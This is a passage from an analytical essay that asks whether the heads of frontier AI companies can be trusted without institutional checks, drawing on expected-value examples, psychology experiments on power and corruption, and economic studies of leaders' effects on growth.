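Brennan and Buchanan also argue that worse-than-average behavior does more harm than better-than-average behavior does good. In their example, half of a country's monopolists act in the public interest and produce as much as competing firms would, while the other half produce less to raise prices. Under standard assumptions, the loss to society grows with the square of the cut in output. If each selfish monopolist cuts output by ten units, it causes a loss of 100, and the average loss across all monopolists is 50. The average cut is five units, which would cause a loss of only 25, so even an accurate estimate of how monopolists behave on average would understate the harm by half.

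The same pattern is less certain to hold for technology leaders. Brennan and Buchanan derive it from the way demand falls as prices rise. A technology leader who brought forward a cure for a major disease might do as much good as another did harm. The case for planning around the worst leaders is strongest where the possible harm far exceeds the possible benefit, as it would if a leader could take over a government.

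### A break-even example

We can work out how likely a bad leader must be before checks are worth having. Suppose a good leader with a free hand yields a benefit of 1, in any unit we like, and a bad one does damage of 20. Checks slow down both of them, so that the good leader yields only 0.7 and the bad one does damage of 3. These numbers are invented to show the method. If *q* is the chance that the leader is bad, the expected results are:

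- without checks: (1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 20 = 1 − 21*q*
- with checks: (1 − *q*) × 0.7 − *q* × 3 = 0.7 − 3.7*q*

The expected results with and without checks are equal when *q* is about 1.7 per cent, and above that figure checks give the better result. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that the leader is good should therefore still want checks, because the expected result is about 0.5 with them and slightly below zero without them.

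The answer depends on the assumptions. If a bad leader still does damage of 15 despite the checks, they are worth having only when *q* is above 5.7 per cent. If a bad leader would do damage of 2 and checks would halve it, *q* must be above 23 per cent. This is why a café owner can reasonably do without elaborate controls on a manager she trusts, while a similar degree of trust in the head of a frontier AI company may not be enough.

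The calculation needs at least a rough estimate of *q*. In *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, Vermeule considers what to do if we have no basis for one. One answer, called maximin, is to choose the arrangement whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, maximin favours checks, because the worst outcome with them is a loss of 3, compared with 20 without them. But maximin would favour checks even if they wiped out the whole benefit of having a good leader. That is a lot to give up for someone who has good reason to think most leaders are good.

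### When nobody can undo the harm

Some people would rather leave leaders free and step in only if one misbehaves. American judges have often taken this approach to government power. Vermeule's *Optimizing Constitutionalism* gives the example of a dispute over whether states could tax companies that did business with the federal government. The Supreme Court had long restricted such taxes, on the principle that a power to tax is a power to destroy. In 1928 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered that this was not so "while this Court sits", since the judges could strike down any destructive tax a state imposed. The Court later adopted his view.

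Acting only after abuse occurs saves paying for protection against abuses that never happen. This works if someone can repair the harm afterwards. For example, if a platform owner closes a translator's account out of spite and a court makes him reopen it, she may lose only a few weeks' income.

Holmes's answer works only if the court still exists and is still obeyed. Vermeule describes the opposite fear, that it may be too late to act once abuses have begun and that the worst of them "will immunize themselves from correction". For instance, an owner might use his network to help elect officials who then drop the case against him.

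*Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that AI could make such a position last unusually long. AI systems might keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator dies, and a power that dominated the world would have no foreign enemies to bring it down. This is an extreme case, and 80,000 Hours calls several of the routes to it speculative.

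Irreversible harm weakens the case for waiting in two ways. A bad leader does more damage because the harm continues. Waiting also won't show us what a leader is like in time to respond if he abuses his power only once nobody can stop him.

Restrictions on leaders can also do irreversible harm. Patients can die while a regulator delays a medicine, and a regulator with sweeping powers may itself be hard to remove. Comparing how easily people could correct each mistake is therefore better than assuming that more checks are always the more cautious choice.

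### How much does a clean record prove?

A leader's supporters may point out that he has held power for years without abusing it. How much this proves depends on how likely a dangerous leader would be to have the same record. Suppose again that one leader in ten is dangerous, with a 5 per cent chance of abusing power each year, and that the rest are harmless. After ten years without abuse, the chance that a leader is dangerous falls from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent, and after 20 years to just under 4 per cent. It would take about 36 years to fall below 1.7 per cent, the level at which checks stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example.

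This assumes that dangerous leaders act on opportunities for abuse at random. If they instead behave perfectly until nobody can stop them, good conduct before then is not evidence that a leader is safe, and the figure stays at 10 per cent.

A leader with bad aims has good reason to wait while a board could dismiss him or investors could withhold money, because an abuse might cost him the power he wants. Brennan and Buchanan observe that people's conduct depends heavily on the rules they live under, so we cannot infer from it how they would behave under different rules. For instance, a founder who treated users well when he needed investors might stop once he had a majority of the votes. Brennan and Buchanan quote Thomas Hobbes, who thought that even if the wicked were a minority, everyone would have to be on guard "because we cannot distinguish them".

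Public statements are weaker evidence still. Angelo reported that Amodei expressed discomfort with the concentration of power. We would hope to hear this from a conscientious leader, but a less conscientious one could easily say the same thing. A leader gives better evidence by doing something a bad leader would probably refuse to do, such as permanently giving up power he could have kept, or turning down a large profit to honour a promise nobody could have enforced.

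Private records can help for a similar reason. Someone writing to a colleague is less likely to be performing for the public. Acton advised historians to rely on letters more than on published histories and claimed, surely exaggerating, that no public figure's reputation had ever survived the release of his private correspondence. A leader whose private messages match his speeches deserves more trust than one whose messages nobody has seen.

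None of this counts against leaders with clean records. If good and bad leaders look the same from outside, an observer who already trusted a leader has no new reason to suspect him, but has less reason to become more confident.

### Can this argument justify too much?

The possibility of abuse is not enough to condemn a power, because people can abuse any useful power. Vermeule quotes Brutus, a pamphleteer who opposed the American constitution and held that people should never authorise their rulers to do anything that could injure them. Taken literally, that would rule out taxes and armies. Madison replied in *Federalist 41* (1788) that we should first ask whether a power is necessary and, if it is, guard against its misuse as well as we can. Vermeule takes this to imply that the best level of abuse is above zero, because preventing all abuse would require giving up things we value more.

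The break-even example meets this objection because it takes account of probabilities. If *q* were below 1.7 per cent, it would favour leaving the leader alone. The example is an argument for restraining the leader and does not settle whether he should have the post at all. The nineteenth-century judge Joseph Story, whom Vermeule quotes on the dangers of a standing army, made the same distinction when he advised Americans to "check the undue exercise of the power, not to withhold it".

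A harder problem is that a large enough disaster can justify almost anything. Suppose a bad leader would do damage of 20 million instead of 20, and checks would reduce it to 3 million. The checks would then be worthwhile even if the chance of a bad leader were only one in fifty million. Former US vice-president Dick Cheney reasoned similarly about terrorism, holding that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

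People who argue from a small chance of catastrophe usually apply the argument to only one danger. Their remedy may carry its own small chance of catastrophe, for instance if officials who took charge of AI companies to protect the public then used them against it. Vermeule criticises excessive precautions on these grounds, but the same criticism may apply to him. Turley writes in a sceptical review, *A Fox in the Hedges*, that Vermeule repeatedly suggests limits on presidents might provoke presidential abuses, while admitting that the possibility is remote. If remote dangers count, those created by the remedy have to count too. It also seems reasonable to ask anyone who predicts a disaster to explain how it would happen and what we would expect to see beforehand if they were right.

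### What checks can cost

Checks may also fail. Vermeule points out that the people supposed to enforce a rule often have little reason to do so when it matters most. For example, judges who fear an attack on the country tend to let a president do what he likes. A company's directors might be just as reluctant to overrule their founder during a crisis.

Even effective checks hinder good leaders as well as bad ones. Brennan and Buchanan accept that a proposed rule requiring the American government to balance its budget might sometimes stop far-sighted politicians from steadying the economy. Similarly, a board that must approve every change to a model might delay an urgent security fix. 80,000 Hours notes that a sole AI developer would have no competitor to tempt it into neglecting safety, so dividing power among several companies may increase other risks.

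Checks can also make leaders worse. Vermeule reports several ways in which rules designed to restrain knaves might create more of them. Strict penalties may lead honest people to think that everyone else is cheating, and those who don't want to be the only ones behaving well may stop. Public-spirited people may also avoid jobs that place them under constant suspicion, leaving those jobs to less trustworthy people.

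This matters because the break-even example treats *q* as fixed. If the chance of a bad leader is 2 per cent, checks improve the expected result slightly, from 0.58 to 0.63. But if they put off so many good candidates that this chance rose to 10 per cent, the result would fall to 0.33, which is worse than having no checks. Vermeule presents such effects as possibilities, and they probably depend on the kind of check. An honest chief executive might resent having to justify every email but accept a board that could dismiss her for serious misconduct.

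Vermeule concludes that we should weigh the dangers of acting against those of not acting, and take only the precautions that do more good than harm. This is sensible, but it does not by itself favour trusting leaders. Someone who weighs both dangers fairly may still find that a small chance of lasting damage outweighs the nuisance of a strong board.

### What would justify reassurance?

The best reassurance comes from the checks on a leader, because outsiders can test those more easily than his motives. One good sign would be that an independent body had overruled him on something he cared about and he had complied. A veto that nobody has ever used may or may not work. We would also want to know that the body could restrain his successor, and that the leader could not abolish it or replace its members when it became inconvenient.

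It would also help if others were likely to discover serious abuse early, while they could still reverse it. If outside inspectors could examine how a company trains its models, staff could report wrongdoing without losing their jobs, and users could easily switch to a rival, then a leader with bad aims could do only limited harm before someone stopped him. Ordinary evidence of good character would then be enough for most purposes.

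If nobody could stop a leader from abusing his power, we would need far stronger evidence about his character. Careful selection might lower the chance of choosing a bad leader, but it would have to succeed with every leader and every successor. By the repeated-risk formula, to keep the chance of abuse by any of five leaders over 20 years below 1 per cent, each leader's risk would have to be less than about one in 10,000 each year. We cannot judge anyone's risk that precisely from interviews and a clean public record.

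## Does holding power change the person who holds it?

The calculations of repeated risk were based on the assumption that a harmless leader stays harmless. If power changes people, that assumption fails, and even an accurate judgement of a leader's character today may be a poor guide to their conduct after ten years with nobody to stop them. Psychologists have studied the question since the 1970s, mostly by giving students power over other people and observing how they use it.

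### Students put in charge

In 1972, David Kipnis ran one of the first experiments on whether power changes the person who holds it. MacLellan (2013), in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, describes how 28 business students supervised workers in a simulated task. Kipnis told half of the students that they could use formal powers, such as raising pay or transferring a worker, while the others had only persuasion. Students with the extra powers relied on persuasion in 16 per cent of their 198 attempts to influence a worker. They also rated their workers lower than the other students did, and fewer of them wanted to meet a worker over coffee (35 per cent, compared with 79 per cent of the others).

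We can learn little from the 16 per cent figure, because offering a pay rise that the job allows is not an abuse, and the other students could only persuade. The change in attitude matters more. Supervisors without formal powers were almost three times as likely as those with them to think that their workers made an effort because they wanted to. A manager who pays people to work harder may come to believe that they work only for the money, and think less of them for it.

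MacLellan repeated the experiment with seven students and reported that they used their powers in only two of 28 attempts. But he counted only threats of punishment, and every student who could raise pay offered to do so. Seven people were also too few to settle the matter. None of the experts he consulted knew of a published replication.

In the first experiment of *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015), 162 students at a Swiss business school each decided once how to divide real money with one or three followers in the same room. A selfish option gave the leader 50 extra points and cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders also had a very selfish option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost the followers 180. Leaders with one follower and no very selfish option had an estimated 39 per cent chance of choosing selfishly. Adding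 either two followers or the very selfish option raised this to about 60 per cent, and adding both raised it to 78 per cent.

The second experiment tested whether people would keep to their own standards. Before the game, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 per cent picked the selfish option, and the researchers announced the result. Then 168 leaders played 15 rounds, each starting with one follower. After five rounds, 72 of them received two more followers, and after ten they could also choose the very selfish option.

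Most leaders had rejected the selfish option beforehand. Among them, 19 per cent of those who gained power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 47 per cent of those whose power stayed low. As leaders gained power, their estimated chance of choosing selfishly in every round of a stage rose from 20 to 25 to 39 per cent, while it stayed at about 14 per cent for leaders whose power stayed low.

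Students who had scored one standard deviation higher on honesty in a personality questionnaire weeks earlier began about a third of a standard deviation lower on selfish choices. But Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty slowed the increase in selfish choices as the students gained power. This is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on a leader's good character, though with only 168 people, the study could have missed a modest protective effect.

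Mead and colleagues (2018) found that power increased selfish behaviour more than twice as steeply in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. They suggest that a growing sense of entitlement may explain the link. However, they measured testosterone without altering it, so something associated with the hormone could be responsible instead.

### Double standards and moral identity

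A leader might also keep his principles but stop applying them to himself. Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010), in *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, asked 61 Dutch students to recall a time when they had power or lacked it. Some then judged whether people may overclaim travel expenses. Others rolled dice in private and reported the total, which decided how many lottery tickets they received. Students who had recalled having power judged overclaiming somewhat more harshly, yet reported higher totals. Power's opposite effects on the two tasks accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation that other factors left unexplained, which is fairly large for such a brief exercise.

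Three more experiments, with 172 students, compared how people judged themselves and others. In one, students rated how acceptable it was to leave extra earnings off a tax return, on a scale up to 9. Those who had recalled having power rated it 7.57 if they did it themselves and 6.63 if someone else did. Students who had recalled lacking power were harder on themselves, rating it 6.84 if they did it and 7.70 if someone else did.

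In a fifth experiment, with 105 students, the double standard disappeared when people recalled power they felt they had not deserved, and they judged themselves more strictly than they judged others. If that result is sound, a founder who is sure he has earned his position may be a greater risk than one who thinks, as Amodei has said of AI leaders, that there is some randomness in who ends up in charge.

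*Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) found that feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour in people with a weak moral identity and with less in people with a strong one. Moral identity is how central being moral is to a person's sense of who they are. The researchers measured it in a survey of working adults and in a laboratory experiment.

This is hard to reconcile with the Swiss result, in which honest leaders' behavior worsened as fast as everyone else's. But the two teams measured different traits, since a person can score high on honesty without seeing morality as central to who they are. DeCelles and colleagues also studied people's sense of their own power, while Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders control over other people's money. That control is closer to a technology leader's situation, so DeCelles's more hopeful result needs testing with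 real power before anyone relies on it to choose a leader.

### Which findings have held up?

Many of these experiments rely on priming, in which researchers try to make people feel powerful by having them recall having power or read words related to it. Priming results have replicated poorly. Evidensity's *Psychology's Reckoning a Decade Later* describes a 2024 review by Giolla and colleagues of 70 replications of social priming studies of all kinds. About 86 per cent of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, compared with 17 per cent of the replications.

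One of the best-known findings about power has failed to replicate. Students who had recalled having power were more likely to draw a letter E on their foreheads so that it read correctly to them and backwards to everyone else. Psychologists took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing another's point of view. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the experiment at many universities and found no evidence of the effect. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, obtained an odds ratio of 0.85, where 1 means no effect, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.33. A replication of a different study, listed in FORRT's atlas of replications, also found no significant difference between the powerful and powerless conditions in a sample of 265 people.

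Some primes may fail because they don't make people feel powerful. In *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, Imada and colleagues (2023) tested common primes in three preregistered studies. The primes did not make people feel more powerful in the first two. In the third they did, but people cared no less about their reputations. Lammers and colleagues argued in a later paper that recalling power changes behaviour only when the memory comes easily, and found this for unethical behaviour too. That might explain some failures, but the explanation comes from researchers who developed the method, and it gives little reason to trust the many earlier studies that never checked.

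The hypocrisy experiments therefore deserve less confidence than their reported effects suggest, since all but one of them used priming. Diederik Stapel, one of the three authors, later admitted fabricating data in other work. According to the online essay *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, Lammers says that the committee investigating Stapel cleared this paper. That removes the suspicion of fraud, but the experiments still need to be replicated.

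Weak primes can't explain all the disappointing results. *The Effects of State Power on Prosocial Behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found that temporary feelings of power had no significant overall effect on how much people helped others. The method researchers used to produce the feeling made no difference, but the visibility of the behaviour did. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) even links greater power to more helpfulness.

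These results count against any simple law that power makes people worse. They don't directly contradict the Swiss experiments, since a person can be generous to strangers and still take money from people they control. *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) used a similar game with real payments and found that leaders with more followers reasoned about moral problems in a less principled way. The best-supported claim is only that people with more control over others' money, and more to gain from misusing it, misuse it more often.

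### From students to founders

A student dividing money for an hour is in a very different position from a founder running a company for decades. Leaders in the second Swiss experiment were 21 years old and earned $59, on average. They were anonymous, and nobody could punish them or remember what they had done. A founder acts under his own name, and journalists and employees watch at least some of his decisions, which may restrain him more than anything in the laboratory restrained the students.

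Other differences suggest the opposite. A few extra dollars would not tempt a billionaire, but the chance to keep control of his company or beat a rival might. He also has years to get used to being obeyed, and colleagues who depend on him for their careers. Experiments that last an afternoon cannot show whether the first effects of power wear off with the novelty or grow stronger as they become habits.

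Kipnis and Bendahan both recruited business students, who may not be typical students. MacLellan cites research in which business students scored higher than working managers on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others. The figures from Kipnis and Bendahan may therefore be too high for people in general, though it is less clear whether they are too high for company founders.

Foulk and colleagues ran a field experiment that was closer to working life, with 108 managers and other leaders from various industries. Over ten working days, the participants did an exercise designed to make them feel powerful on half the days and a neutral one on the rest. They treated other people worse on the days when they felt powerful. This shows that feeling powerful can worsen even experienced managers' behavior, but the exercise did not change their actual authority.

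The experiments are therefore better at showing what can happen than at predicting how often it will. Nobody can use a rise from 39 to 78 per cent in a money game to calculate the chance that a particular chief executive will abuse his position.

### Changed, revealed or selected

Suppose the café manager shares out shifts fairly for two years, the owner moves abroad, and a year later the manager's friends have all the best evening shifts. The waiters can't tell from the rota which of three explanations is right. The job may have changed her, so that she now feels entitled to favours she would once have thought wrong. She may always have wanted to help her friends and waited until the owner stopped looking. Or she may have applied for the job because she liked the idea of having people depend on her, while fairer colleagues never applied.

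It is hard to tell from records of real leaders' misconduct whether power corrupted them, because, as Bendahan and colleagues point out, people who are already corrupt may be the ones who seek power. Their experiments avoided this problem by appointing leaders at random, so a desire for power could not have affected who became a leader.

Self-selection may still matter outside the laboratory, and even inside it. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners, and ended the experiment early because the guards had become abusive. But all the students had volunteered, and Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* argues that they were not a fair sample of the public.

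Random appointment cannot separate the other two explanations, because people will behave worse on average whether power changes their values or only lets them act on the values they already had. One way to tell these apart is to measure people before they gain power. If power reveals character, people who differed slightly beforehand should differ more once they have it. The results on moral identity fit this pattern, as does an experiment by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh, which MacLellan describes, in which students divided work between themselves and absent partners. Those who generally thought about other people's needs took on more of the work, while those who thought in terms of exchange left more of it to their partners. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* summarises a review of this research by the psychologist Melissa Williams, who lists personality, individualism, values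 and the desire for power among the traits that guide how leaders use their position.

In the Swiss study, even people with good honesty scores behaved worse over time. Power may have changed them, but they also had more power at each stage and could take more in the last one. Someone who had always been willing to break a rule for 150 points but not for 50 would look honest at first and corrupt later without having changed. To show a change of character, researchers would have to hold people's power constant for months and see whether their conduct still got worse, then take the power away and see whether the bad conduct continued. Until someone does this, the evidence that circumstances affect conduct is much stronger than the evidence that power permanently alters anyone.

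Each explanation calls for a different kind of vetting. If power changes people, an assessment before appointment shows only what they were like at the start, so somebody has to repeat it later. If power reveals people, vetting can work, but interviews and declared principles are poor evidence, since the Swiss leaders had declared excellent principles minutes earlier. A better test would be how a candidate treated people who could do nothing for him when he thought nobody would check. If the wrong people seek power, whoever chooses the leader should look beyond the candidates who put themselves forward, though this can't be done with a founder who has already appointed himself.

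### How long a good opinion should last

Even a small chance that a harmless leader turns dangerous can cancel out the reassurance of a clean record. Take 1,000 leaders with the same risks as in the earlier example, so that 100 of them are dangerous. After one year, five of the 100 have abused their power and 95 still have clean records. Suppose that one in 200 of the 900 harmless leaders also turns dangerous during the year, which adds four or five dangerous leaders with clean records. Of the 995 leaders with clean records, 10 per cent are then dangerous, the same share as at the start of the year.

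At that rate of change, good conduct never makes a leader less likely to be dangerous, however long it lasts. If one harmless leader in 100 became dangerous each year, the share of dangerous leaders among those with clean records would rise to about 14 per cent after ten years and 16 per cent after twenty, whereas it fell when nobody's character changed. These rates are invented, and no experiment has measured the real one.

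The experiments provide more evidence about the effects of gaining power than about the effects of time. Leaders whose power stayed low behaved much the same in the last rounds as in the first, while those who gained power behaved worse within a single session. A favourable judgement of a leader is therefore most reliable for the amount of power he had when it was made. It should lapse if he gains much more power or if an important check on him disappears. Otherwise, it seems sensible to renew it every few years, using evidence from people who work under him.

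The judgement that the head of a frontier AI company can be trusted may become outdated without anyone noticing. His share of the votes can stay the same for a decade while the models he controls become far more capable, so he may come to hold much more power than he had when investors and colleagues decided to trust him.

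## When do a leader's intentions make a difference?

An outdated judgement of a leader's character does harm only if his character affects what happens. People have long disagreed about whether it does. Tolstoy thought famous leaders take credit for events beyond anyone's control, while the historian Thomas Carlyle thought a few individuals largely decide the course of history. Economists have tested whether leaders matter by studying heads of government, whose influence should show up in records of economic growth.

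### When a ruler dies

Comparing growth under different leaders can mislead, because leaders often lose power when the economy is bad. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They left out assassinations, which may be a response to events in the country. Their data covered 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and included 57 such deaths. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before and after, and tested whether the change was unusually large for that country.

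Growth changed more than usual after these deaths. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six of the others) adds 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, enough to make an economy 16 per cent larger after a decade than it would otherwise have been. When they repeated the test as if each death had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected if the deaths caused the change.

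On average, growth did not change after a leader died, because some countries had lost a good leader and others a bad one. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and by 5.9 per cent afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died.

The effect came from autocracies, where a leader one standard deviation better added 2.1 points a year. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies. Among autocrats, they found strong effects where there were no political parties and none where parties existed. The effects were also much stronger where there was no legislature. These comparisons rest on small numbers of leaders' deaths. Autocracies also differ from democracies in how they choose and remove leaders, so weaker checks may not fully explain the results.

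If power steadily made rulers worse, the death of a long-serving ruler should bring a bigger improvement than the death of a newcomer. Jones and Olken found no such pattern, though their sample of 57 deaths may be too small to reveal it.

In this study, a leader's "quality" means anything about him that affects growth, including his competence and his theories as well as his intentions. Machel may well have believed that nationalising land would help the people who farmed it. The leaders' deaths therefore show that it matters who is in charge when few people can stop him, but good intentions are only part of what makes someone the right person.

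### Which leaders deserve the credit?

We can know that leaders matter in general without knowing which ones were good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to identify the good ones with a method that education researchers use to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. They subtracted each year's regional growth from the country's growth under each leader, then compared the result with growth under the country's other leaders. They then moved each estimate towards zero, and moved it further if the leader had served briefly or the country's growth was erratic, because luck could then explain more of the record.

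Of 646 leaders who served at least three years, only 44 had an effect on economic growth that Easterly and Pennings could distinguish from zero. Seretse Khama of Botswana ranked first, and Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore was also among the 44. Deng Xiaoping, who often gets the credit for China's boom, was not, partly because China's growth was erratic and partly because it was also high under most of its other leaders. When one leader's country grew a percentage point faster than another's, the estimated difference between the two leaders' effects was on average only 0.17 points.

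This is compatible with the evidence from deaths in office. Easterly and Pennings also estimate that the quality of leaders varies considerably, and somewhat more in autocracies, though that difference could be due to chance. But growth is about twice as erratic in autocracies than in democracies, which makes good and bad rulers there harder to recognise. Their method could also miss the effect of a leader like Deng, whose reforms may have changed China permanently and so raised growth under his successors.

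Research on companies has found something similar. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, counted chief executives as powerful if, for example, they had founded the company or were the only insider on its board. Share returns varied more at companies with powerful chief executives, as we would expect if those companies depended more on one person's judgement. Some research on takeovers suggests the opposite, that powerful chief executives avoid the most extreme results.

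The effect of any one chief executive may be small. Board Agenda (2021) reports a study by Bris and Zargari in which chief executives explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in share returns. That figure probably understates their importance, because a share price already reflects what investors expect of the chief executive. It also measures only the effect on shareholders, and a founder who changed what three billion people see each day might barely move the share price.

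A technology company's success is weak evidence that its leader has good judgement, let alone good values. Meta and Alphabet grew while the whole industry was growing, and nobody can observe how they would have done under different leaders.

### Why weak checks make character matter more

The break-even example shows why a leader's values matter most when nobody can stop him. In its invented figures, replacing a bad leader with a good one improves the result by 21 without checks, nearly six times the improvement of 3.7 with them.

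Small improvements in how leaders are selected also matter more when their power is unchecked. If better vetting cuts the chance of a bad leader from 5 per cent to 4 per cent, the expected result improves by 0.21 without checks and by about 0.04 with them.

A leader's intentions matter a great deal when nobody can overrule the leader. Someone who thinks that nobody can overrule Zuckerberg at Meta has more reason to care what he wants than someone who thinks the board could restrain him. People who worry about the structure of power sometimes treat intentions as a distraction, but their own view gives them reason to care about intentions for as long as the structure stays as it is. Similarly, anyone who says that everything depends on having the right person in charge has conceded that the structure is weak, because their claim implies that nothing else would stop the wrong person.

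Better checks on technology leaders will take years to build, and some may never be built. In the meantime, we should want careful and decent people to hold these leadership jobs, and should care if worse people replace them.

### Values inside the machine

AI gives a leader's values another way to affect people. A café manager's values affect her staff through the decisions she makes herself. The head of a frontier AI company can also have his values built into a system that makes or shapes decisions for millions of people.

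A model first learns from a vast amount of text, which lets it imitate many outlooks. The company then writes down how it wants the model to behave. People or other models compare possible answers using those guidelines, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The company can also add standing instructions to each conversation, which users usually don't see. At every stage, somebody decides what counts as a better answer.

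Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether she should join a strike. One company's guidelines might favour answers that explain her legal rights, while another's might favour stressing the risk to patients. Both answers could be accurate and polite. The nurse sees only one of them, and can't easily tell that another company would have steered her differently.

A central argument of Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* (May 2026), is that the moral vision of those who control AI becomes a hidden infrastructure that shapes people's lives. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Leo also supported regulation and called for a moral reassessment of powerful platforms and of the concentration of computing resources among companies and billionaires. A billionaire co-founder of Anthropic took part in the encyclical's launch, and critics complained that the Vatican was tacitly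 endorsing the company.

The comparison to infrastructure supports both sides of the dispute. If a few people's moral outlook will shape schools, hospitals and offices, it matters a great deal whether that outlook is humane. But infrastructure is hard to replace once everyone has built on it, and a humane outlook may be wrong about something important. People who had no part in choosing that outlook would need a way to find out what it was and get it changed.

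### "Better us than them"

If a leader's values matter this much, people who think their values are good have a reason to try to lead. Anthropic has argued for years that powerful AI is probably coming whatever it does, so developers who care about safety should be among the leaders.

The argument has four steps:

- Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whether or not we do.
- We would be more careful with it than whoever would otherwise lead.
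- Leading would let us improve the outcome, for instance by setting standards that others copy.
- Our taking part would not make things worse in some other way that cancels out the benefit.

All four could be true. If a reckless company is about to gain an overwhelming lead, a careful company that stays out to avoid complicity may help nobody.

The fourth step is easy to overlook. Suppose a reckless developer working alone would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A careful developer, whose own chance would be 2 per cent, enters the field and has an even chance of overtaking the first. The overall risk falls to 6 per cent. But if competition makes both companies hurry and adds four percentage points to the risk from each, the overall risk returns to 10 per cent, and the newcomer's good intentions have not reduced it, even though it is the more careful of the two.

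The second step is weak for a different reason: every contender can make the same claim. Musk and Altman helped to found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control the most powerful AI. In 2021 a group left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, partly over concerns about safety. Musk, who had also left OpenAI, started xAI in 2023 and presented it as a more truthful alternative. If the leaders of five companies each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least four are wrong, and outsiders can't tell from their claims which one, if any, is right.

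Altman sees this motive in his rival Musk. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) quotes his remark that Musk "desperately wants the world to be saved", but only if Musk can be the one to save it. In the same collection of essays, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that technology leaders do much of what they do because they believe that they alone think far enough ahead to protect humanity from extinction.

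Even if all four steps hold, they give a careful company a reason to stay ahead of a careless one, but no reason to resist a check that would bind both. A company that truly feared its rival should welcome such a check.

### Would a benevolent ruler be so bad?

Some people go further and think that a wise leader with unchecked power would do better than any system of checks. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) sets out the economic case for this view before testing it. An elected government may give in to organised lobbies, or spend too much on voters' immediate wants and too little on roads and ports that bring benefits decades later. An autocrat who cared about the country could ignore both pressures. The economist Mancur Olson argued that even a selfish ruler who expects to stay has some reason to look after his subjects, much as a rancher looks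 after his cattle. But a rancher does so only while the cattle are worth more to him alive, and a selfish ruler's concern for his subjects likewise lasts only while it benefits him.

Research on companies offers some support for strong leaders. Zheng, a researcher at Oxford's Saïd Business School, finds that boards are less likely to dismiss powerful chief executives in uncertain times. These chief executives perform better without being paid more, so Zheng thinks boards keep them because they are useful. They may act faster and be more willing to tell the board what they know. But boards could still dismiss these executives, so the finding offers little support for having leaders nobody can remove.

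Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew is the usual example of benevolent autocracy. Its economy grew by 6.3 per cent per person a year during his three decades in power, and Easterly and Pennings credit him personally with about 2.1 percentage points of that. We have to count other autocrats too when judging autocracy as a system, although it might tempt a country that could be sure of getting a leader like Lee.

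Rizio and Skali compared economic growth under autocrats with what would be expected by chance, using data from 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. Autocrats whose countries grew unusually fast were about as common as expected, but those whose countries grew unusually slowly were significantly more common. Growth under the apparently successful autocrats was also no higher than in the years before they took power, so they seem to have inherited good times. Inherited bad times can't explain the results of the unsuccessful ones, because growth fell after they took power.

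Mobutu Sese Seko's rule of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, shows how much harm a leader can do. Income per person fell by more than half during his 32 years in power, while he built up a fortune of around $5 billion. In 1977 his relatives took $71 million from the national bank, and nobody could punish them.

Easterly and Pennings's list shows a milder version of the same result. Leaders from outside the established democracies make up 73 per cent of the sample, so we would expect them to account for about 19 of the 26 leaders with clearly good effects, but they account for 15. They account for 13 of the 18 with clearly bad effects, as expected. Some of the shortfall in good leaders probably arises because steady growth in democracies makes good leaders easier to detect there. Still, neither study finds the surplus of excellent autocrats that the case for benevolent rule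 depends on.

Some autocrats who did well may have been constrained. Rizio and Skali describe a theory by Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu in which a powerful elite can remove the ruler at any time. If the elite insists on growth, the ruler will deliver it whether or not he is benevolent. Outsiders, unable to see this check on his power, could then wrongly credit the growth to his good intentions.

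All these studies measure growth, which is a narrow test of benevolence because a ruler can make a country rich and still imprison his critics. The writer C. S. Lewis doubted that a ruler's sincerity would help, and thought it better to live under "robber barons than under omnipotent moral busybodies". A ruler who believes he is improving people has no obvious reason to stop, while a greedy one may stop when he has enough.

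### Technologists as benevolent dictators

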